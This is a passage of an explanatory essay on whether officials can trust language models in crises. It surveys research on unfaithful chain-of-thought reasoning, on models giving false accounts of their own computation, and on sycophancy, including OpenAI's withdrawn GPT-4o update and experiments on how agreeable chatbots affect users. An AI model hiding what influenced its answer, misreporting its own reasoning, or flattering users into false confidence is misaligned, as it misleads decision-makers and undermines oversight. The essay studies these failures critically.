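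Altering the prompt comes closest to sensitivity analysis. An aide can delete the minister's own opinion, swap the names of the two countries or reverse the order of the options, and see whether the assessment changes. If the model recommends restraint for one country and force for the other on identical facts, something other than those facts is affecting the answer. This takes much less computing than auditing CovidSim. Twenty alterations with ten runs each make 200 short conversations, which a program can complete in an afternoon without a supercomputer.

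Deciding what to alter is harder for a prompt than for CovidSim. CovidSim's inputs are stored in files, so Edeling and colleagues could count them and give each uncertain one a plausible range. A prompt has no list of inputs. If it contains 20 phrases and each has one reasonable alternative, there are 2^20, or about a million, ways to write it, and nobody can say in advance which phrases matter. An assessment that stays the same through 20 alterations may still change with the twenty-first. An official also usually cannot see the developer's hidden instructions, let alone vary them.

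### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

The chain of thought seems to offer something better, because the model writes out its reasoning step by step. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. They cannot observe the cause directly, so most experiments introduce a known one. The researcher asks a question, asks it again with a hint that points to a particular option, and keeps the cases in which the model switches to that option. The hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

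In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues biased prompts towards particular answers and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the bias. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always A. In another, the user suggested an answer. The models, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, leaned towards whichever option the prompt favoured. The largest drop in accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks, 36 percentage points, came when the user suggested a wrong answer. The models gave plausible arguments for the wrong option. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations supporting biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

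Those models wrote short explanations because the prompt told them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models to work through problems at length before answering, which could have made the text more faithful. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Some resembled what an official might type, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. Others implied wrongdoing, such as a message that gave the answer and said it came from unauthorised access to a system.

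When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both rates were lower on harder questions. The unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. A reader who takes length as a sign of honesty would tend to trust the unfaithful ones more.

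These rates make silence weak evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that her own stated opinion swayed an answer. She reads the chain of thought and finds no mention of it. If the text reveals such an influence 25% of the time and never reports one falsely, the chance that her opinion swayed the answer is now

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 43%

Reading several pages of reasoning has lowered her estimate by only seven points. She would learn more by asking the question again without including her opinion.

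A good objection to these experiments is that a model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, so the text may not mention the hint even if the model needs the text for harder work. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the test later in 2025 with hints that took several steps of calculation to use. When a model needed to write out the steps to use a hint, its chain of thought almost always revealed the hint. On this evidence, the text is a fairly good record of reasoning that the model could not have done without writing it down.

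How much reading a model's chain of thought helps in a crisis depends on the question. If the model works out how many days a convoy needs to reach the border, each step depends on the one before, so an aide can follow the calculation and find an error. Concluding that the president is bluffing requires no calculation. A model can reach that conclusion because of a phrase in the prompt, then write a page defending it, when it could have defended the opposite view just as fluently. Several developers also show users only a summary of the chain of thought, which can omit details an auditor would want.

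### Studying the network itself

Some researchers trace the computation inside the network instead of using the model's own account of its reasoning. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. They identified internal patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas, followed how one pattern activates another, and then suppressed or altered patterns to see whether the answer changed as they expected.

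In one of the researchers' examples, the network added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the total, the other worked out that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. People usually explain addition that way, so the model had learned to write the explanation from human text and had learned to do the sum separately. In another example, a user suggested the answer to a hard calculation, and the model worked backwards from the suggestion to produce a step that would lead to it.

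This kind of evidence is stronger than anything in the chain of thought, because researchers can change the supposed cause and observe the effect. But Lindsey and colleagues could satisfactorily explain the model's behavior on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A prompt of a few dozen words could take an expert hours to analyze, and a briefing on a border crisis may run to thousands of words. For most commercial models, only the developer has the access needed for this work, so a government would have to ask the company to audit its own product.

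A model's statements about itself are sometimes right. In a later experiment, Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about one time in five. So a model's report can reflect its internal state, but it does so far too unreliably for an official to depend on it.

### Reading the code or asking the chatbot

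Some of the older models were hard for outsiders to inspect. VRYAN was secret, Bueno de Mesquita did not publish his program, and CovidSim's 15,000 lines of code were hard for almost anyone outside the team to follow. A minister in March 2020 could not have questioned the code, but a minister today can ask a chatbot what it has assumed, in her own words and at any hour.

However, CovidSim's obscurity could be fixed. Programmers tidied the code within months, someone outside the team reran it, and other researchers found the three inputs that mattered most. Some developers publish a language model's learned numbers, which lets outsiders run and study the model, but the numbers have no labels such as "latent period". Researchers will not be able to turn them into a list of assumptions, even with more effort, unless the methods for studying networks improve a great deal.

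Questioning a chatbot is most useful when the reply contains something to check. If an official asks, "What evidence would count against this assessment?", she may get a list of troop movements and statements that her staff can look up, and the list is useful whatever process produced it. If she asks, "Why did you conclude this?", she may get an account of the model's workings that her staff cannot check and that may be false. The danger is that this account sounds as informative as the list, so she may think the model's reasoning has been explained to her, an impression she would not get from a program she could not read.

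### What the rules on checking models require

Governments already have rules for testing models before anyone relies on them. The British civil service follows the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), which requires assurance for all analysis. The analyst who does the work and the assurer who checks it must be different people. Analysts should also keep a log that records each assumption, its estimated effect and reliability, and who made and approved it. Verification means checking whether the analysis meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it suits its intended purpose.

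This edition covers AI, which it usually treats as a "black box", a model whose workings are not visible or easy to explain. For such models, it puts more weight on expert judgment of the output, and it suggests testing generative AI against "ground truths", meaning questions with known answers. It also defines analysis broadly enough to include a chatbot's assessment if somebody uses it to make a decision. This guidance is hard to follow in practice, because an official who types a question into a chatbot and acts on the reply has both commissioned the analysis and accepted it, with no assurer in between. She also can't fill in an assumptions log for a model that has no list of assumptions.

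The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) requires verification and validation of models that support the department's decisions throughout the models' life cycles. An accreditation authority must also certify each model for a "specific intended use", including the class of problems it will address. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately.

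The instruction does not mention AI. It defines a model as a physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system or process, which may or may not cover a chatbot. If it does, someone would have to accredit the chatbot separately for each serious use, such as convoy calculations or judging a president's intentions. If it does not, the agency must approve a war game's figures for a rival's tank force, but this instruction would not require it to approve a chatbot's description of the same force. The department has other policies on testing AI, but a rule that requires approval for each specific use fits badly with its order to give users new models within 30 days of release.

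Bank regulators have described most fully what a critic of a model needs. In April 2026, three American agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It calls for "effective challenge" by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to force a change. The KGB officers in London who thought Moscow was mistaken understood the model but lacked the standing to force a change. The guidance also warns that even a sound and accurate model is risky if people misuse it, as the KGB did with VRYAN's score.

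A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI (agentic systems carry out tasks as well as answering questions) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of these tools under their general obligations. The agencies also plan to ask for information on how banks use them. The guidance is itself unenforceable, and it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Still, the exclusion is awkward because the detailed guidance on validation covers a bank's loan-default formula but not the chatbot that a director consults about the same loans.

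All three sets of rules are written for situations where there is time to test, and two of them allow exceptions for emergencies. The Government Analysis Function accepts that the need for an urgent analysis may outweigh the risk of poor quality. The Federal Reserve allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validation, provided that the bank tells those concerned about the model's limitations and considers restricting its use. Leaders in a crisis will nearly always qualify for such an exception, so a ministry that expects to consult a chatbot during a crisis would have to test it beforehand and repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the model. A good score on questions about past crises, the obvious choice for such tests, may reflect memory more than judgment, because the training data probably includes accounts of how those crises ended.

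## How language models come to agree with their users

Tests on past crises would also miss errors that depend on who is asking. A language model's answer can change when the user mentions which answer she expects, whereas CovidSim, given the same inputs, projects much the same number of deaths whether the prime minister favours or opposes a lockdown.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues gave an early demonstration that language models tend to agree with their users. They tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. When the user added a wrong guess to a question and said "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised, and some switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake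 on 98% of questions. The assistants also judged an argument more favourably if the user claimed to like it. Developers have since replaced all five models, but they still train models on people's preferences, so the explanation that Sharma and colleagues proposed still matters.

### How training rewards agreement

Preference training can produce sycophancy even if nobody asks for agreement. Raters only need to choose agreeable answers slightly more often than equally good answers that contradict the user.

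Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had published. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They then estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored more truthful answers.

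Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices will score it higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. Developers usually train the language model to earn high scores while penalising it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is

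odds of agreeing afterwards = odds before × exp(score advantage / β)

If the odds of agreement were even before training and β is 0.1, they become exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. The model now agrees 88% of the time, though the raters preferred agreement just 55% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally analyzes this kind of amplification (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the method). Training strengthens agreement if the more agreeable of a model's possible answers tend to earn higher rewards.

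In practice, training has mixed effects on sycophancy. Two kinds of sycophancy decreased when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model for Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers, but two kinds increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model was already sycophantic before that stage, so its earlier training probably contributed.

The reward model was least reliable on difficult subjects. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

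Later work suggests that raters are not solely to blame. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement with a user's claim. In three preference datasets, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one more often than the rejected answer was, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

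When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, raters' preference for agreeable answers varied by dataset. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In a dataset that sampled raters across five countries to capture diverse values, raters slightly favored the less agreeable answer, by 2.3 points. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by changing which raters they ask and how they ask them.

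Developers also use language models as raters, which can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then trained a small model under 20 such sets of instructions. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions rewarded the opposite values. The effect was modest, especially since they had picked the values most likely to cause trouble. With 20 values picked at random, some sets of instructions increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

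### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

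The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the company's early diagnosis, and outsiders cannot rerun the training to test it.

OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the sycophancy for a related reason. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went by the users' reactions. An agreeable model tends to do well in any trial that measures whether users are pleased, so their approval was weak evidence that it gave good advice. OpenAI later began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. A ministry that chose its chatbot by asking staff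 which one they preferred would be relying on the same weak evidence.

### What agreement does to users

The largest study of these effects is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used about 3,000 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

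The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% figure is probably a difference in percentage points, since the study's charts label each model with its difference from the human rate. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so 48% more. In all the Reddit posts, the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

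In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. All three were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan of analysis before collecting data. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how the average ratings of people who received agreeable replies differed from those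 of people who received critical ones.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Cheng and colleagues also examined the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among participants, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeable one.

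Participants also rated the agreeable system as better and more trustworthy. Their trust in its competence was 6% to 8% higher, and they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. A warm tone did not significantly change how right people felt. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but the reply affected their judgment of the dispute just as much.

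The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as support. The differences in the table therefore combine any increase in certainty from agreement with any decrease from criticism. In the live chats, the researchers also had no independent verdict on the conflict, and some participants may have been right to feel wronged.

A letter in reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, takes the results as evidence of a causal link between how developers align models and how people behave afterwards. It also presents them as evidence of a central tension in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. The causal claim goes slightly further than the experiments, which varied the replies people received, not how developers trained the models. The claim also depends on evidence that training makes models more agreeable, and that evidence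 is more mixed.

### From personal conflicts to statecraft

Like these participants, a minister in a dispute with a neighbouring government describes it from her own side. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. In a border crisis, the minister needs the neighbouring government's perspective to predict its response.

The effect may not be the same size for a minister. The participants had no staff to consult or intelligence reports to read, and the researchers measured what they said they would do rather than what they did. The participants were also asking who had behaved badly, while a minister usually asks whether a plan will work, which can eventually be checked against events. A minister may have firmer views than the participants did, or be more used to hearing objections.

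The results on trust are harder to dismiss. If people trust an advisor more because it agrees with them, a minister's growing confidence in her chatbot gives her staff little evidence of its accuracy. Usage figures are also weak evidence, because staff may return more often to a tool that agrees with them. This is a weakness in the Department of War's plan to make funding depend mainly on usage and "mission impact".

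### Asking instead of telling

Users can reduce sycophancy by changing how they write. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rewrote 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine as ten statements each. For example, "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" became "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta." Other versions began with "I believe" or "I am convinced", attributed the view to "the user", or denied the claim. Three models answered all 440 prompts, and two language models scored the answers for flattery, excessive agreement and three similar faults.

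The models showed almost no sycophancy in response to questions, and their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher in response to statements. The UK AI Security Institute describes this as a gap on the graders' scale, which runs from 0 to 15, so the difference is about 3.6 points. It does not mean that the models agreed with 24% more of the statements.

Sycophancy scores rose when the user sounded more certain. Most of the increase came between a plain statement and "I believe", and "I am convinced" added only a little more. Views stated in the first person drew more sycophancy than the same views attributed to "the user".

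Dubois and colleagues then tried several remedies on the statements. The estimates below come from their statistical model. Only the differences between the estimates are meaningful, and a lower estimate means less sycophancy.

| Instruction | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Simply answer | 1.13 |
| Answer without being sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Rewrite the statement as a question, then answer | 0.16 |
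| Answer a question that another model has rewritten from the statement | −0.55 |

Part of the gap between questions and statements is almost inevitable, because a model cannot agree with an opinion the user has not given. The third row is stronger evidence because the model had read the user's opinion and still became less sycophantic. The topics had no agreed answers, so the study cannot show that questions make advice more accurate. Two of the three tested models also served as graders, although the analysis allowed for differences between graders.

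A minister could easily apply the finding by asking "How is the neighbour likely to respond to a blockade?" instead of typing "The blockade will bring them to the table within a month." Adding a question mark to her statement is not enough if the wording still shows what she thinks. Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that someone who asks "Are movies getting longer, or is it just me?" will probably be told yes, and so will someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

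### Measurements on recent models

A neutral question also helps little if the chatbot already has the minister's opinions in its memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each designed to draw undeserved agreement with the user's claim, and had a language model judge the answers. Its verdicts matched those of human judges about 92% of the time.

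When the models had no information about the user, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. Differences this large mean that sycophancy in language models is avoidable, and that a government's choice of model matters a great deal. Developers have since released newer models, so an official cannot assume that her model would score like any of these.

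Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. Earlier conversation that revealed a user's personality also raised the rate, by about two points. In 2025, OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

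The user's attitude also mattered. Before the researchers added any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled little willingness to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that welcomed it. Chatbots, like staff, may therefore disagree less with a leader who dislikes being contradicted.

A profile raised inappropriate agreement about as much when the claim had serious consequences (7.0 points) as when the consequences were moderate (6.9 points). Dubois and colleagues found less sycophancy on medical topics than on hobbies, however, and suggest this may reflect stronger safeguards on medical topics. If so, protection depends on whether developers trained the model for the subject, and a minister cannot easily find out whether they did so for blockades. These rates also come from tests with invented users and messages designed to elicit sycophancy,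 so they do not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

### Counting one opinion twice

Suppose a leader thinks a plan has a 60% chance of success. She tells a chatbot that she favours it, and the chatbot replies that the plan is sound. She treats this as an independent opinion, three times likelier if the plan is sound than if it is not. Her odds of success were 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so she calculates

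new odds = 1.5 × 3 = 4.5

which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. If the chatbot would have endorsed whatever she favoured, its reply was equally likely either way. She should have multiplied by 1 and stayed at 60%, because she has learned nothing about the plan. If failure would cost three times what success would gain, she should act only above 75%, so the echo has changed her decision. If she asks again in different words and counts the answer as a third opinion, she reaches 93%.

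The KGB's analysts made the same error when they treated reports written to satisfy headquarters as independent signs of an attack. Their loop took weeks and involved officers who knew the reports were weak, whereas the leader's loop with a language model takes a minute and need not involve anyone else.

Most chatbots fall somewhere between an echo and an honest adviser. Suppose hers simply agrees in 60% of its replies and gives an honest assessment in the rest. An honest assessment is favourable 75% of the time if the plan is sound and 25% if it is not. The chance that she hears an endorsement is then

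if the plan is sound: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9

if it is not: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7

The endorsement multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so it should raise her estimate only to 66%. If just 10% of its replies were automatic agreement, she could reasonably raise her estimate to 78%. An objection is equally strong evidence in both cases, because a sycophantic reply would never contain one, and it should lower her estimate to 33%.

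In Batista and Griffiths' formal model of this error, the user states a hypothesis and the chatbot supplies examples that fit it, which she takes for a fair sample of the world. Each user tends to become surer of the hypothesis she proposed, but the average belief in each hypothesis across many such users does not change, so as a group they get no closer to the truth.

They tested the prediction on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. When the chatbot had no special instructions, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When it gave random even numbers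 instead, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points.

The ordinary chatbot produced results statistically equivalent to those of a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. The task took about five minutes and its outcome had no consequences, so the figures would not transfer to cabinet decisions. But the study does show that true examples can mislead people, because 8, 10, 12 fits both the real rule and the mistaken guess.

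A leader who knows all this still does not know how sycophantic her chatbot is. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who reason perfectly from what they are told. Each user exchanged up to 100 rounds of messages with a chatbot, and the researchers counted how many users became at least 99% sure of something false. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but half did when the chatbot always said whatever best supported the user's stated view. Even a chatbot that did this in a tenth of its replies misled significantly more users than an impartial one.

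Warning the simulated users that the chatbot might be sycophantic helped a great deal but did not solve the problem. Warned users soon noticed when a chatbot nearly always agreed with them and discounted what it said, so moderately sycophantic chatbots misled them more often than extremely sycophantic ones. The simulated users had no other source of information, so they faced harsher conditions than a leader in a ministry, who can ask someone else.

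Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that could state only true facts but chose the ones that best supported the user's view. It misled unwarned users less often than a chatbot that could invent facts, but it misled warned users more often, probably because a biased selection of true facts is harder to detect than invented facts. Checking the sources behind such an answer would not reveal the bias, because each fact would be true.

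## Agreeable machines compared with flattering advisers and groupthink

Human advisers also mislead leaders by agreeing with them. Members of a close-knit group may keep quiet about their doubts to preserve unity, while a courtier agrees because it helps his career. A sycophantic language model can leave a leader just as badly informed, but it has no group to keep united and no career to advance. Some precautions that work on people may therefore fail on it, and others may work better.

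### Silence before the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President John F. Kennedy had approved the plan after meetings at which almost nobody argued against it. The psychologist Irving Janis made this decision a leading example of groupthink, a word coined in Fortune's *Groupthink* (1952) to criticise conformity in American life.

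Janis argued in *Groupthink*, an essay from the early 1970s, that members of a cohesive group can want agreement so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. He distinguished this from keeping quiet out of fear. Victims of groupthink suppress their doubts without meaning to, because they have absorbed the group's norms and come to believe in the plan.

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, sent President Kennedy a memo with strong objections but raised only "a few timid questions" at the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took Schlesinger aside and told him not to push the matter. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group. The president asked more sceptical questions than most, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately. When he polled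 the members at the most important meeting, he did not call on Schlesinger.

According to Janis, members of a group caught in groupthink assume that anyone who says nothing agrees. Suppose a leader has eight advisers, each with a 50% chance of privately doubting a bad plan and a 20% chance of doubting a good one. If everyone with doubts spoke up, hearing no doubts would multiply the odds that the plan is good by (0.8/0.5)^8, or about 43. If only one doubter in ten speaks up, each adviser stays silent about a bad plan 95% of the time and about a good one 98% of the time, so eight silences multiply the odds by only about 1.3. A leader who was 60% confident in the plan should then become 66% confident, but she will become 98% confident if she assumes that all doubters speak up.

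### How well the theory of groupthink has held up

The theory became famous long before researchers had tested it properly. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical investigations. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the experiments and case studies and found little support for the theory's central idea. Janis had thought group cohesion was the most important cause of groupthink, but in most experiments it had little or no such effect. In one, by Carrie Leana, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more than members of cohesive ones.

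In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten historical decisions. They agreed with Janis about which of his original cases fitted the pattern of groupthink, but they too found no support for cohesion as a cause. In *Groupthink*, a sceptical review, Aldag (2022) cites an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two held, and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction.

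The experiments do give fairly consistent support to another cause Janis named, a leader who promotes a preferred solution. Groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions. In Leana's experiment, when a directive leader announced a solution early, groups tended to accept it, although their members privately agreed with it less.

Leana's result looks more like courtier behaviour, because people who had absorbed their group's norms should have agreed in private too. Clark McCauley similarly concluded in 1989 that the Bay of Pigs decision and the escalation in Vietnam had involved compliance, meaning public agreement without private acceptance. Paul 't Hart found "anticipatory compliance" in the Iran-Contra affair, a secret arms deal of the 1980s in which President Reagan's aides went along with what they thought he wanted. Documents released since Janis wrote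 also suggest that Kennedy judged the Bay of Pigs invasion largely by its political consequences, which leaves less for group dynamics to explain.

The best-supported part of the theory is therefore about what the leader does. A user who tells a chatbot her opinion before asking for advice does much the same thing as a leader who announces a solution early.

### Why a subordinate leans towards the boss's view

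Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that subordinates can have a reason to agree with their boss even when the boss wants the truth. This happens when nobody will learn the right answer in time to judge the work. The boss wants her analyst to work hard on an estimate, but she can check it only against her own rougher one, so she rewards him for coming close to hers.

If he has no idea what she thinks, this works well. His honest answer is also his best guess at hers, and harder work improves both. But once he has a hint of her opinion, his most profitable report is a mixture of the two. In a simple version of the model, with independent errors and no other information,

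report = w × hint + (1 − w) × own estimate

w = (σ_own² + σ_boss²) / (σ_own² + σ_boss² + σ_hint²)

where the three σs are the typical errors in his estimate, in hers and in his guess about hers.

Suppose a minister privately thinks a neighbour's army needs 10 days to prepare an attack, and her estimates are typically off by 4 days. Her analyst's evidence points to 20 days, with a typical error of 3. He has heard that she thinks 10, but such gossip is usually off by about 5 days. The formula gives w = 25/50 = 0.5, so he reports 15 days.

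If she takes his report as honest, the best weight to give it is 16/(16 + 9), or 0.64, which brings her to 13.2 days. His real estimate of 20 would have brought her to 16.4. She could work out that estimate if she knew how he slants his reports and exactly what he had heard. If she can only assume that he guessed her view correctly, she can remove the slant on average, but she loses some of what he knew, and her reconstruction of his estimate has a typical error of 5.8 days, almost twice that of the original.

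The obvious remedy is for the boss to hide her opinion until the report is in. In the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that real bosses with yes-men usually do the opposite. He suggests that they want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Nyman and Cummins's *Yes-Men in Tournaments* presents a related model of employees competing for promotion. It finds that yes-men appear when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little further information arrives, as is the case in many crises.

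Preference training resembles the contract in Prendergast's model. Raters often cannot tell which answer is right, so they score a reply partly by how well it fits what they already believe. The trained model then gets each user's opinion from the prompt, whereas a worker might have to learn a manager's opinion through gossip. Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Developers can instead reward correct answers directly in some subjects, but seldom on questions about a foreign government's intentions.

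### Flattery and power

For *Set up for a Fall* (2011), Park, Westphal and Stern surveyed the chief executives of American public companies and more than 3,000 managers and directors who dealt with them. Over a year, the average colleague exaggerated their praise for a chief executive's strategic insight 3.6 times and overstated their agreement 3.3 times.

The 451 chief executives in the final sample tended to be more overconfident the more flattery they received, rating their own judgment and leadership higher than others did. The overconfidence associated with flattery made them less likely to change strategy after poor results. The correlation between flattery and overconfidence was a modest 0.24, and a survey cannot prove that one caused the other, since vain executives may attract flatterers. But the results held when the researchers allowed for the executives' earlier overconfidence.

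Park and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a courtier's flattery may be hard to see through, even though the courtier's interests are usually known. People readily recognise flattery of somebody else but are less likely to be cynical about flattery of themselves. Compliments can influence even people who suspect insincerity. Skilled flatterers also disguise their praise, for instance as a request for advice.

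Powerful people also listen less to advice that would change their minds. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports four studies. In the first, 208 people about to start business school rated their own power at work, and their colleagues rated how readily they took advice. In two others, the researchers varied how powerful participants felt. More powerful people consistently took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgment. In the fourth study, they were also less accurate.

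A leader can thus be hard to advise but easy to flatter, because an adviser who disagrees has to move her from her first estimate, while one who agrees only has to make her more confident in it. A chatbot may make this worse, since Dubois and colleagues found that models were more sycophantic when users sounded more certain, although their tests did not involve leaders.

### The machine beside the courtier

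| | Groupthink | Courtier | Sycophantic language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of agreement | A wish to keep the group united | Career, budget or favour | Training that rewarded agreeable answers |
| Source of the leader's view | Meetings | Hints, gossip or past decisions | The prompt, earlier conversation or stored memory |
| Shared errors | Usually, because members follow one another | Sometimes, though rivals want different things | Often, across copies of the same model |
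| Cost of dissent | Colleagues' disapproval | Lost promotion or access | None to the model |
| Whether the leader can discount it | Poorly, because silence looks like consent | Partly, if she knows his interests | Poorly from one answer, better from repeated tests |

If an air force chief recommends bombing, a minister knows that he may want a larger role for his aircraft, and she can ask the army or the treasury for another opinion. She has no comparable reason to suspect a chatbot. As Wavell Room (2025), a British defence commentary site, puts it, the machine has "no fear of its Commander, and no career aspirations". This can easily lead her to think it is neutral, as some of Cheng and colleagues' participants did when they called an agreeable system "objective". The developer does have an interest in pleasing users, but the minister cannot tell from this which answer to distrust.

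Wavell Room also calls sycophancy a feature of the AI's architecture. This is too pessimistic, because the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested differed greatly in sycophancy, even though most share the same basic design.

When several people consult the same model, the result depends on whose opinion each person gives it. If six ministers each tell the model their own view, it may support all six, which would harden their disagreements instead of producing groupthink. If all six paste in the prime minister's memorandum, it may endorse the memorandum every time. Rival courtiers would rarely agree so completely, and a leader can learn from their quarrels.

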